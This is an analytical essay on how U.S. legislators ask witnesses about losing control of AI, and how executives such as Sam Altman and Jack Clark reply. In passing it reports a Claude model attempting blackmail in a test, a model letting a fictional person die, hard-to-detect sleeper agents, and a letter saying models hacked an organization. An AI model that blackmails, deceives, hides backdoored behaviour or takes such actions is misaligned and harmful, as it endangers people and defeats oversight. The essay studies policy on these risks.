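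He wanted Congress to set up a classified program to measure the risks of losing control of AI systems and of others turning them into weapons. He said that if uncontrollable systems seemed close, the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China about limits that both sides could verify.

Two members spoke of superintelligence after Beall did. Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, credited his testimony with making clear that superintelligence was one of the largest "existential threats". Beall had not said "existential" aloud, so she was probably drawing on his written testimony. Torres, a New York Democrat, did not credit him. His phrase, a "race for artificial superintelligence", is close to Beall's, but he meant a race between the United States and China whose winner would set the rules for everyone else. He may have taken the term from Beall, but he did not mention loss of control.

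### Do members only repeat witnesses?

When Beall mentioned that the designers of AI were buying bunkers, he acknowledged that he was repeating a point from a member, Krishnamoorthi. In his opening statement, before any witness spoke, Krishnamoorthi had shown a quotation about a bunker from an OpenAI scientist and had said that AI should be "aligned with human values".

Moran, a Texas Republican, is a better example of a member introducing an idea, because the witnesses had not mentioned automated AI research in their opening remarks. He said that programmers once wrote each rule a program followed, and that AI systems now effectively write their own rules and would soon do their own research and development. Beall agreed and said that a system that could build its own successors was "the very clear red line in which the danger starts". Moran then adopted that red line. He said he was still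 learning about the subject but did not say from whom.

Members with technical training need to learn the least from witnesses. *What Washington Says About AGI* rates three of them, all House Democrats, among the strongest members on AI safety. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, used neural networks to study particle collisions in the 1990s. Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree from Stanford and has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies.

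Beyer's statement is the most useful one in the survey for this question because he disagrees with experts. He said that many people in the industry dismiss the danger and say that general AI is far off, or that "we can always unplug it", and that he didn't want to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously.

But the three quotations are public statements, not questions to witnesses. None of the three men took part in the hearings of July 2023, September 2024 or June 2025. Members without such training asked the questions about loss of control at those hearings, so being on the right committee seems to matter more than having a relevant degree.

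The survey's heading for this group, "Those who know the technology fear it", is too strong. The survey started with the members most concerned about safety and found that three had technical backgrounds. Testing the claim would require starting with all the members who have technical backgrounds and counting how many are worried. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, is not on the survey's list of 21 members.

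## How legislators word questions about loss of control

When members have only five minutes, the wording of a question strongly affects the answer. A witness can simply say no to "Should I be worried?", but a witness asked for a red line is under pressure to name one. Members who ask about control, or come close to it, mostly use one of five forms. The table sorts questions by wording alone, so it includes some that do not count as control questions under the coding rule applied above to the June 2025 House hearing.

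| Form | Example | What a witness can easily answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Neal Dunn (R), June 25, 2025, on the test in which Claude tried blackmail: "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" | Reassurance |
| Timeline | John McGuire (R), Sept. 17, 2025, on the "singularity": "when do you think we will have that?" | A date, or "not soon" |
| Red line | Nathaniel Moran (R), June 25, 2025: where is the line that the Chinese must not cross? | A threshold |
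| Race | Dusty Johnson (R), June 25, 2025: how much could getting safety right hurt the chances of beating China? | A tradeoff, or a denial that there is one |
| Film or history | Ritchie Torres (D), June 25, 2025: is the Manhattan Project the right model for competing with China? | A verdict on the comparison |

Members also combine these forms. Ted Cruz's question about when Skynet would go online, for example, was a timeline question with a film attached.

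### Worries and timelines

Dunn told Jack Clark of Anthropic he was concerned that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. He asked for reasons only if Clark's answer was no. Clark said no, explaining that American companies study this behavior and publish what they find. He added that nobody would know if Chinese models behaved the same way, and that severe risks could come from China. Dunn then asked about Chinese AI. The subject had moved from loss of control to China within one answer, although the model that tried blackmail was American. After a second answer, about hidden behavior in Chinese models, Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

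Timeline questions came up most at a September 17, 2025 hearing of the House Oversight Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation (CHRG-119hhrg61734). The chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, spoke of a "global technology race" when she announced the hearing in the committee's *Mace Announces Hearing on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

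Mace's opening statement also began with the race, comparing it to earlier contests over space and nuclear technology. She said that some experts expected "artificial general intelligence or the singularity" within a few years, while others thought it was decades away, if possible at all. Mace treated the two as one event, but general AI could arrive without a singularity, which usually means the point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what comes next.

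Mace cited Elon Musk's forecast that the singularity would come in 2026 and asked Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, when he expected it. Hammond called 2026 aggressive and leaned toward 2029. Mace then asked what the biggest concern would be once the singularity came. Hammond said it was that "we lose control in some manner", either over the AI systems themselves or because powerful systems would spread faster than institutions could adapt. Mace described the danger as AI that could "hack every system, every grid everywhere".

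Mace got a clearer statement about control by asking an open question about the biggest concern than by asking about dates. It helped that she asked Hammond, because Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, another of the three witnesses, had just told the subcommittee that she was far more skeptical of general AI and existential threats.

In a second round of questions, Mace asked how China smuggles chips, then asked all three witnesses, "Is China our greatest threat?" Turner Lee and Kinsey Fabrizio, who heads the Consumer Technology Association, said yes. Hammond had said only "Certainly on the chip" when Mace moved on.

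McGuire, a Virginia Republican, wrongly said that Hammond, one of the witnesses, had predicted the singularity for 2026. He then asked the other two witnesses for their dates. Both expected it to take longer, but neither named a year, and McGuire went on to ask whether China uses AI to manipulate its people. Even when a witness gives a date, a timeline question can leave open whether anyone will be able to control what arrives.

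Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, came closer to the subject when he read out a passage by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, so the first one would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Burlison stopped before the end of Good's 1965 sentence, which adds the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Without that condition the passage is only about progress, and Burlison asked Hammond for recent successes in AI that improves itself.

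In the second round, Burlison asked how people could give AI values when they cannot agree on what free speech means. Hammond called this an unsolved problem and said the question was how to make autonomous systems reliably follow human values. Burlison's is probably the only question in the hearing that a coder would count as a control question. He then turned to data privacy and the daily calls he gets from strangers who want to buy his rental homes.

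### Red lines

Red-line questions are the most useful kind for anyone drafting a law, because the legislator is asking for a threshold. Two members asked red-line questions in June 2025, and both asked about China.

Dunn asked Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, which "strategically destabilizing red lines" to watch for in Chinese AI. Mahnken did not name one, but he worried that Chinese commanders would look to AI for the perfect plan and let algorithms decide for them. Delegating too much is one way to lose control, though neither man described it in those terms.

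Moran asked Mark Beall what line "we cannot allow the Chinese" to cross. Beall said the red line was a system that could build its own successors, regardless of which country built it. He said AI systems are grown more than built, and that nobody can open one up and reason about all its details.

Moran said he absolutely agreed, though minutes earlier he had asked how the United States could "best harness" automated AI research. If Beall is right, the danger begins with automated AI research, and an American company that achieved it first would be the first to cross the line. Moran did not mention the conflict. He said the line recalled the days when the United States became a superpower, and he ended with "We have to win this race".

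Clark had touched on the problem when he answered the question about harnessing. He said nobody would want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor, so developers had to solve the safety problems of automated research "or else, you will lose the race". Even then, the reason he gave for keeping AI under control was to help beat China.

Beall's line would also be hard to write into law. Three months later, Hammond told the Oversight subcommittee that self-improvement was arriving gradually, starting with AI that writes code for AI engineers and AI that discovers new algorithms. A law would have to specify how much of the work AI may do before a company crosses the line, which Moran did not ask about.

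### Films and wartime analogies

Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* at the June hearing. He said it showed the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army that has "broken loose from human control". He called the army a form of AGI, which he defined as able to act without people. In his next sentence he said China was making an "all-out push to dominate AGI" and would use it to watch and suppress Americans.

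These are different dangers. In the film nobody controls the machines, so a government that built them would be among their victims, but a Chinese government that could use general AI to suppress Americans would still control it. Krishnamoorthi went on to cover both cases, saying that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe. He also mentioned a bill he was preparing, the AGI Safety Act.

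The clip was part of an opening statement, so no witness had to respond to it. When he questioned Clark, Krishnamoorthi instead asked him to confirm that a model had let a fictional person die in an experiment. Clark said that the company puts its models in extreme situations and studies what they do. "So the answer is yes", Krishnamoorthi said, and Clark said it was. A yes-or-no question like this gets a fact into the record quickly, but it doesn't help anyone find out why the model did it or whether the company has been able to stop it.

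Torres compared the competition with China to the race with Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. He asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right way to think about this or a "false analogy".

Torres asked a fair question, but it was about organization. Clark answered that private companies had created frontier AI, unlike the atomic bomb, but that the Manhattan Project had been right to keep the most important resources in the United States, which for AI are energy and computing power. Torres spent most of his remaining time on energy. He said China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States a little over 50, and he criticized a bill that would all but repeal tax credits for clean energy.

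Before the first test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and concluded that it would not. Torres could have asked Clark whether anyone had made a similar calculation for superintelligence.

Films and analogies let members raise a technical subject without technical words, which is probably why members have kept using them since Cruz's first Skynet question in 2016. The risk is that witnesses will discuss the film or analogy instead of the subject.

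### Safety and speed

Johnson told Clark that safety and speed seemed to him like "conflicting values". He asked how substantial the risk was that getting safety right would hurt the country's ability to win the race. Clark said there was no tradeoff so far. He said that airbags and seat belts had helped the car market grow, and safety would make American AI more attractive than Chinese AI.

Johnson replied that he wanted to believe this, but that resources were scarce. He then asked Mahnken whether prioritizing safety "to too great a degree" could slow the country down. The phrase "too great" already assumes an excess, so the question had only one possible answer. "Absolutely. Absolutely", said Mahnken, who suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

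Johnson acknowledged safety, saying that the country needed to get it right and that he didn't want to suggest a zero-sum game. But in his question he weighed safety only against the danger of losing to China. If the winner of the race lost control of its systems, as Beall had warned, its lead would be of little use. To cover that case, Johnson would also have needed to ask whether moving too fast could make the country less safe.

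### Two Senate hearings in 2023

Two Senate hearings in the fall of 2023 dealt less with the race with China, so they show what members ask when that race is not the main subject. The first, held by a subcommittee on emerging threats on September 19, is printed in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Mitt Romney of Utah, its senior Republican, both said they were more focused on AI's dangers than on its benefits.

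Romney said AI posed "enormous risks to humanity at large", and that 76-year-olds like him would not figure out how to regulate it because they could barely use their smartphones. After the witnesses spoke, he said the hearing had not calmed his nerves and that he understood about half of their recommendations.

Romney had already decided that he was worried, so he asked what to do. He said that if he ran a bank facing several threats at once, he would put someone in charge and let that person hire the experts. He asked whether the Department of Homeland Security or a new agency should have that role for AI, how the country would get from no safeguards to the ones the witnesses recommended, and "How much time do we have to do it?"

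Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation answered that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, but that none had clear authority over an AI system that would predictably get millions of people killed. He said that authority could go to an independent agency or to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said the government was short of people who understood AI.

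Dewey Murdick, who ran a technology policy center at Georgetown University, said there was no time to lose in collecting reports of harms that were already happening. Although no senator had mentioned Skynet that day, he said of "things like Skynet", "I think we got some time there".

The threats Romney described were bad actors with AI and quantum computers that could break into a bank's systems. He did not mention AI that escapes its developers, so his questions do not count as control questions. Still, he raised his worry more effectively than Dunn did. Dunn asked whether his was justified and got reassurance, while Romney took his for granted and got a list of agencies. At the end, Allen apologized to Romney that the panel had not quite answered his questions, and said the government should consider a new agency, or a new office within an existing one, for increasingly general AI systems.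 The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI* reproduces Romney's statement and questions but none of the replies.

Hassan did ask about control. She told Murdick that catastrophic risks could come from powerful AI systems that behave in unintended ways, for instance while managing critical infrastructure. She then asked whether research into fundamentally safe AI would benefit from sustained federal investment. Murdick, who ran a research center, said yes. He also said he knew of no clear way to build the hardware she had in mind to keep an AI system from acting harmfully. Hassan returned to the subject near the end and asked which research questions mattered most. Alstott pointed to interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system as it makes a decision. He warned that interpretability techniques have to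 keep pace with the systems they examine.

The second hearing, on November 8, was about the philosophy of AI. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired it, opened with the Industrial Revolution, which brought mass production but also child labor and the weapons of two world wars. He said that AI carried risks for democracy, civil liberties and "even our human agency". His mention of human agency could have led to questions about control.

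The witnesses had other priorities. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told the senators that the emphasis on general intelligence was a chimera and a distraction from tools that could make workers better at their jobs. He said automation accounted for more than half of the rise in American inequality. Margaret Hu, a law professor, said that either the law would govern AI or AI would govern the law. She was talking about constitutional rights such as privacy, not about machines taking over. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, warned that a future in which people write the questions and leave the answers to machines would be "an authoritarian's paradise".

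Adkins reports no question from senators about losing control of AI. In Adkins's account, Peters asked whether there was any merit in leaving innovation unrestricted, and all three witnesses were against it. Laphonza Butler, a California Democrat, raised the surveillance of disadvantaged communities. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, worried about college graduates losing their jobs. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wanted laws that would do more than patch each problem as it came up. Loss of control came up mainly because the witnesses wanted to resist the idea that people cannot control AI, a narrative they thought Congress could change by regulating AI.

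### Does the race crowd out control?

Talk of a race with China probably leaves less room for questions about control. In June 2025, most of the hearing time went to China and other subjects. Hendrix reported that Republican members emphasized staying ahead of China at a May 21, 2025, House hearing about AI regulation and American leadership. A discussion that begins with control can also turn to the race, as it did when Clark answered Dunn. Johnson's question made it sound as though safety might cause the country to lose the race.

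The race with China can also give members a way to bring up loss of control. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party exists to study competition with China, so members who ask there about losing control of AI have a reason to mention China. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Beall, a witness, had earlier described the danger of losing control as a second race, which put it in terms the committee already used.

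The tally for that hearing gives the second view some support. Three of the eight members who asked about competition with China (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn and Moran) also asked a question about control, compared with one of the six who did not (Tokuda). The numbers are small, but they give no sign that interest in competition with China keeps members from asking about control.

Members can ask about loss of control without bringing up the race. Richard Blumenthal asked three such questions in July 2023, and Hassan asked hers two months later. But the November 2023 hearing suggests that such questions don't necessarily come up when the race is absent. The choice of witnesses seems to matter more. Blumenthal's witnesses included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the House members heard from Clark and Beall. The November panel included a witness who thought general AI was a distraction, and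 none who had come to warn about losing control of it.

The race with China probably has more effect on which remedies members will discuss. Export controls and more electricity fit easily into a plan to beat China, and so does testing, which Clark presented as a way to sell American AI abroad. Limits on what American companies may build do not fit, and neither does an agreement with China. Beall had proposed a dialogue with Beijing, but only Seth Moulton of Massachusetts asked about international norms, and he was asking about autonomous weapons. Moran was given a red line and agreed with it, but nobody asked what Congress should do if an American company reached it first.

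## How witnesses answer

Witnesses sometimes answer questions about losing control of AI directly. Those who would rather not can answer an easier question, reassure the member, point to a rival country, or propose a process for finding out. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered an easier question in May 2023. In June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic reassured a worried congressman and then pointed to China.

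### Five kinds of reply

Much of the research on evasive answers concerns television interviews. In a 1993 paper, the psychologists Peter Bull and Kate Mayer studied interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock from the 1987 British election campaign. They sorted the ways the two failed to reply into eleven groups, including attacking the question, declining to answer it and answering only part of it.

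In experiments published in 2011, Todd Rogers and Michael Norton tested whether audiences notice when a politician dodges a question. People often missed the dodge when the politician answered a question similar to the one the moderator had asked. More people noticed when the researchers kept the moderator's question on the screen. Senators in a hearing room have to remember the question, while a reader of the transcript can see it just above the reply.

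Witnesses probably have fewer options than politicians on television, since it is unwise to attack a question from someone who may write the rules for your company. Five labels cover most replies to control questions. Two readers should usually agree on them if they follow these steps:

1. Note what the question asks for, such as a fact, a judgment, a reason or a proposal.
2. If the reply supplies it, label the reply an answer, even if it is vague or wrong. "I don't know" counts.
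3. Add any other label in the table whose description fits. A reply can have several.

| Label | What the witness does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Supplies what the question asked for | Mark Beall, asked for a red line, names AI that can build its own successors |
| Easier question | Answers a related question instead | Altman, asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target: "I think we shouldn't allow that" |
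| Reassurance | Says that the danger is small or that someone is dealing with it | Clark to Neal Dunn: "You shouldn't be worried" |
| Rival country | Moves the danger abroad, though the question was not about another country | Clark to Dunn, on severe risks from Chinese models |
| Process | Describes or proposes studying, testing or consulting, though the question asked for something else | Clark, asked whether some outside checks should be mandatory: "it is too early" |

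The drone example comes from the May 2023 hearing. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked what AI could do, and Altman answered with what the law should allow. When Graham followed up with "Well, can it be done?", Altman said, "Sure."

"Process" is the hardest label to apply because members often ask for a process. At the same hearing, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI to kill everyone, intentionally or not, and asked what two or three reforms they would adopt. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits. His reply counts as an answer because Kennedy had asked for proposals. It would have been labeled "process" if Kennedy had asked how likely AI was to kill everyone.

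Legislators asked six control questions at the June 2025 House hearing. Jill Tokuda asked three of them too late for anyone to reply. Clark answered the other three, though Raja Krishnamoorthi had to ask twice. By this measure Clark was not evasive, so the complaints about his testimony must be about what his answers left out.

### Altman's worst fear

Richard Blumenthal opened the May 16, 2023, hearing by saying that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. The witnesses then took an oath, as is customary in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and each senator had seven minutes for questions.

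Blumenthal quoted a statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared his concern.

Altman wrote the quoted words in a 2015 blog post, before he co-founded OpenAI. He was writing about machines that might wipe people out, not about jobs.

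But he replied about jobs. He said he expected a significant impact that would be hard to predict, and that the jobs that followed would be better. He asked the senators to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and said that people had a great deal of control over how they used it. These remarks about GPT-4 were the closest he came to the quotation's subject, superhuman machines.

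Blumenthal asked two questions, and Altman answered only the one about jobs. It is hard to call this a dodge, because the senator had suggested the easier subject himself. Altman could have explained that he had meant human extinction, but few witnesses would interrupt a friendly chairman to correct him.

Blumenthal asked the other two witnesses for their reactions. Christina Montgomery of IBM talked about training, including a pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. Gary Marcus, the New York University psychologist, said general AI might be 50 years away but would replace a large fraction of human jobs when it came. He then said he didn't know whether he was allowed to do this, but he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, "and he never told us what his worst fear actually is".

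Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman talked about jobs for a few more sentences, then said his worst fears were that "the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many different ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", he said, adding that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent that.

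Altman's reply conveys how large the harm might be but not what would cause it. It could describe a pandemic started by a terrorist or a system that nobody could switch off. Blumenthal did not ask which of the many possible causes Altman had in mind, but thanked the witnesses for coming, and the next senator began.

Altman gave specific answers when senators pressed him. When Kennedy asked for plain English, Altman described his proposed test for models that copy themselves. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which capabilities should bring a model under a licensing law. Altman said he would rather follow up with Ossoff's office than answer off the cuff, but when Ossoff insisted on an opinion, he named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Both senators had asked for particular items, whereas Blumenthal's question about a nightmare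 had allowed a vague answer.

People who relied on summaries of the hearing could easily have missed the exchange. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) wrote in a memo the same day that Blumenthal asked whether the witnesses were concerned about job losses and that Altman expected more jobs in the end. The memo left out the quotation about humanity, Marcus's challenge and Altman's reply to it.

### Dunn's question and Clark's reassurance

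Two years later Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him, the way Claude had blackmailed a fictional executive in an Anthropic test. The transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party records no oath for the witnesses.

Clark said Dunn shouldn't be worried because AI companies do this kind of safety research, publish it openly and increasingly do it with the government. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models. He thought Congress might instead focus on maintaining a culture in which American companies publish such research, and on studying Chinese models for the same behavior.

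Dunn then asked about "sleeper" behavior in Chinese models. Clark said a planted sleeper agent was very hard to find, and that one of the company's teams would need about a month to test a single model for it. Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better" and moved on to mistakes Congress might make.

Dunn's unease was reasonable. Clark had just cited safety research as the reason not to worry, but when Dunn asked about a particular danger, that research showed the danger was hard to detect.

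Publishing safety research does give some reassurance. A company that reveals an embarrassing result about its best model is probably less likely to hide others, and outsiders can repeat the test. Dunn knew about the blackmail only because Clark had written about it in his newsletter. Clark's reason would have been a good one if Dunn had asked whether he would hear about problems with American AI.

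But Dunn had asked whether the problem could hurt him, and finding a problem doesn't fix it. If a carmaker publishes a test in which the steering fails, customers have a reason to trust the company, but also a reason not to drive the car until the company shows that it has fixed the steering. Clark did not mention a fix for the blackmail, and the usual safety training had not reliably removed the sleeper agents.

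The reassurance also depends on companies continuing to publish, and Clark mentioned nothing that requires them to. He seemed to recognize this when he asked for a culture that would sustain the practice.

Clark also told Dunn that he would know about such behavior if it occurred in leading American models, but later events cast doubt on that. According to Greg Casar's letter of August 2026, Anthropic took months to notice that its own models had hacked another organization, so it could not have disclosed the hack during that time.

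Clark could have repeated a better reason from his opening statement, that nobody had yet seen such behavior outside a test. In the summer of 2025, that was a fairly good reason for a congressman to worry less about his banking data. But it was temporary, because Clark had also told the committee that far more powerful systems could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar objection in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, his commentary on the hearing. He agreed with Clark's call for more published research but said it "doesn't actually explain why you shouldn't worry".

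### Altman in 2023 and in 2025

The mood was very different when Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025. Blumenthal had opened the 2023 hearing by playing a fake recording of his own voice and regretting that Congress had failed to regulate social media. Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported government guidance on testing AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025).

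The table compares what Altman said at the two hearings. The 2025 quotations come from Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, which mixes real quotations with satirical paraphrase. The table uses only real quotations.

| Subject | May 16, 2023 | May 8, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation in general | Government intervention "will be critical" | "some policy is good", but "I'm more afraid that it could go too far" |
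| Rules before release | Suggested licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models | Called such a requirement "disastrous" |
| Standards | A government agency should make sure that companies meet safety standards | On standards from the government's standards institute: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." |
| Jobs | "there will be far greater jobs on the other side of this" | Change "could be pretty fast" |

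Accounts differ on what Altman called disastrous. According to a news summary that Mowshowitz quotes, it was a rule requiring developers to vet their systems before release. According to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, it was a rule requiring government approval before release. Altman was presumably objecting to a legal duty and not to testing, since OpenAI already vetted its own models and he had told senators in 2023 that it spent more than six months testing GPT-4. On either account he had changed his position, because in 2023 he had suggested both licensing and testing requirements.

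He still accepted some regulation. When Amy Klobuchar asked whether guardrails should depend on the level of risk, he said this made "a lot of sense" to him. He also said that of course there would be rules. The only clear reason he gave for his new caution about regulation was that he had "learned more about how the world works".

Senators also said less about danger. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, thanked the witnesses for helping him sleep better. He said he had been worried about "Terminator and Skynet coming after us", but now knew that the witnesses were "behind the wheel". He then asked each of them for five words on what they needed from the government to win the race. Brad Smith of Microsoft started with "More electricians". Cruz, who had asked witnesses about Skynet in 2016 and 2017, chaired the hearing.

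Mowshowitz counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk at the hearing and none of existential risk. But the subject did come up in his account, when John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the singularity. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Altman talked about AI that improves itself and called for humility and some caution.

In 2025 Altman sounded more worried about Blumenthal's nightmare of job losses and said less about his own nightmare. In 2023 he had described the history of technology as one long revolution in which people keep finding better work. In 2025 Gary Peters of Michigan reminded him that he had once said in private that AI put upwards of 70 percent of jobs at risk. Altman replied that the difference this time was "the potential speed".

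Several things had changed since 2023. Altman told the committee that more than 500 million people a week now used ChatGPT, so OpenAI had more to lose from a licensing rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had announced a global expansion of Stargate, its $500 billion data center project, the day before he testified. It also described the hearing as all about winning the AI race. Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which was very different from the mood in 2023. Cruz, the chairman, had also just called the idea of a licensing agency foolish.

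Altman's fear of regulation grew between 2023 and 2025, while AI moved closer to the point where he had wanted regulation to begin. He might still say that he had been consistent. In 2023 he told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for systems approaching general AI, not for the models of the day, and the models of 2025 might still have fallen below that threshold. He also warned Peter Welch of Vermont, according to Akin Gump, that an agency could slow American companies enough for China to catch up.

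### Do company witnesses say too little or too much?

Critics have accused company witnesses both of saying too much and of saying too little. The first complaint is usually that their conduct doesn't match their warnings, since one might argue that a person who truly expected disaster would slow down. After the 2023 hearing, Sarah West of the AI Now Institute called it "such an irony" to hear concern about harms from people who were rapidly releasing their systems for commercial use. She noted that Altman had given no sign of slowing the development of ChatGPT.

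Rachel Leach argues that visions of the future hide AI's present harms, which supports a similar suspicion. Warnings can also help a company commercially. Marcus told the senators that one risk of a new agency was regulatory capture, in which the rules look strict but mainly keep out small companies. Large companies could afford licenses, and frightening testimony could help bring about a licensing requirement. This explanation is weak in Altman's case because he asked the senators to spare startups, researchers and open-source developers, and by 2025 he no longer wanted licenses.

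Others think company witnesses say too little, and Mowshowitz criticized Clark for this. He wrote that Anthropic "knows it is worse than you know" and keeps this to itself because it thinks silence is good strategy. His best evidence is a set of answers in which Clark said less than Anthropic or its leaders had said elsewhere. He offers no direct evidence of what the company privately believes.

Jobs are the clearest case. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked Clark which communities were most at risk from automation, and Ro Khanna asked what to do about young graduates who can't find work. Clark recommended collecting more data from AI companies. Khanna asked, "Any other ideas?" and Clark repeated that they had to start with data. He did not mention that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within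 five years. Beall, who did not work for an AI company, then told Khanna that he feared a future in which people were "not just unemployed, but they are unemployable".

On loss of control, Clark was also milder than Amodei, who had warned senators in 2023 of a threat to humanity. Clark spoke of "accident risks" and of systems that take actions their creators did not intend. He did not tell the committee that anyone at Anthropic had the fear of extinction that Helen Toner described to senators in 2024.

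Clark's answer to Khanna about testing is his hardest to defend. Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require verification by a third party, even if that party only checked whether a company had met its own standards. Clark said it was too early, because experts first had to design the tests and agree on them. That is a reason not to require a common test, but it doesn't explain why an outsider couldn't check whether a company had met its own standards. Amodei had admitted in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy and had asked for mandatory testing anyway. Mowshowitz thought Clark should have answered yes.

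Altman's statements follow the same pattern. He was blunter about extinction in a 2015 blog post than under oath in 2023, when he had a product to sell, and he said even less about it in 2025. For these two companies, then, the record supports the complaint that witnesses understate the risk more than the complaint that they exaggerate it. Two companies are a small sample, and West's point about conduct holds either way, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more powerful models.

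Clark has a good defense on several points. He described the blackmail test in his opening statement, although it reflected badly on his company's most advanced model. He gave a date for very powerful AI, so anyone can hold him to it. He told Khanna that standard tests for national security dangers should ideally exist within a year. When members discussed a ban on state AI laws, he said that states should keep the option to act if there is no federal framework. He also openly disagreed with Dusty Johnson's view that safety and speed conflict. Mowshowitz largely agreed with Clark on that point, and acknowledged that Clark had said many helpful things and said them well.

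Being blunt was harder in a committee devoted to competition with China. Thomas Mahnken, the defense strategist sitting beside Clark, complained that too much of the conversation about AI focused on "all the bad things that could happen". Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, since some of its senior people had worked for the Biden administration or for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded work on AI safety. Clark replied that the company had a simple goal, to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". Mowshowitz called this reply deeply disappointing, though he said he understood the strategic bind. A company witness who talks about extinction before that committee may seem to confirm that the company has an agenda.

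Still, Beall was blunter than Clark at the same hearing, and that doesn't seem to have hurt his reception. Tokuda based her questions about loss of control on his testimony, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, adopted his red line.

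## Whether answers are followed up during the hearing and in the written record

Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked three questions about loss of control at the June 2025 House hearing, but her time ran out before anyone could answer. When that happens, a member may still get a reply during a colleague's turn, in a second round or in writing. Members with time left can repeat a question if they dislike the first reply.

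### Asking again in the room

Asking again is the quickest way to follow up, and it often works. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the September 2023 hearing, for example, Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked William Dally of Nvidia how to decide which AI models should need a license. Dally called it a tough question and talked about balancing risk against American leadership. Ossoff pointed out that a law would have to define the regulated products in words. Dally then said the line should depend on what the model does, so that one choosing medical procedures would face regulation and one controlling a building's temperature would not.

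Ossoff was already over his time, but the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, gave him a couple of extra minutes because he had waited so long for his turn. Members of a large House committee rarely get that much extra time. Even a member with time for a second question may drop the subject, as Neal Dunn did when he moved from Claude's blackmail to Chinese models.

Members also follow up on each other's questions, but selectively. In June 2025, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, spoke after Dunn and began by following up, across party lines, on Dunn's exchange about the mistakes Congress might make. He noted that Thomas Mahnken, the defense strategist, had named two such mistakes, leaving AI to the free market and regulating it too much. No member who spoke after Dunn mentioned the blackmail test, though Jack Clark of Anthropic brought it up again himself.

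Witnesses occasionally follow up on unanswered questions for the members, as Gary Marcus did when he pointed out that Sam Altman had never named his worst fear.

Unlike the June hearing, the May 2023 Senate hearing had a second round. It gave senators their best chance that day to discuss control, because Altman asked them to. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said it was appropriate that the hearing had spent most of its time on current risks, but also important to talk about how to confront the challenges of more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal replied, "Having talked to you privately, I agree", added that the increased danger might be closer than many people appreciated, and gave the floor to Josh Hawley.

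Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had been keeping a list of harms that included lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behavior and opinions, and damage to elections, but not loss of control. He pressed the witnesses hard on whether they would support a six-month pause in AI development. Altman said that OpenAI expected to find something one day that would require a pause, "but we don't see that yet", and Hawley followed up by asking, "You don't see what yet?"

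Altman said OpenAI had found no reason to stop training its next model, and nothing that made it worry about creating something dangerous "even in that process". He then added, "But that may happen."

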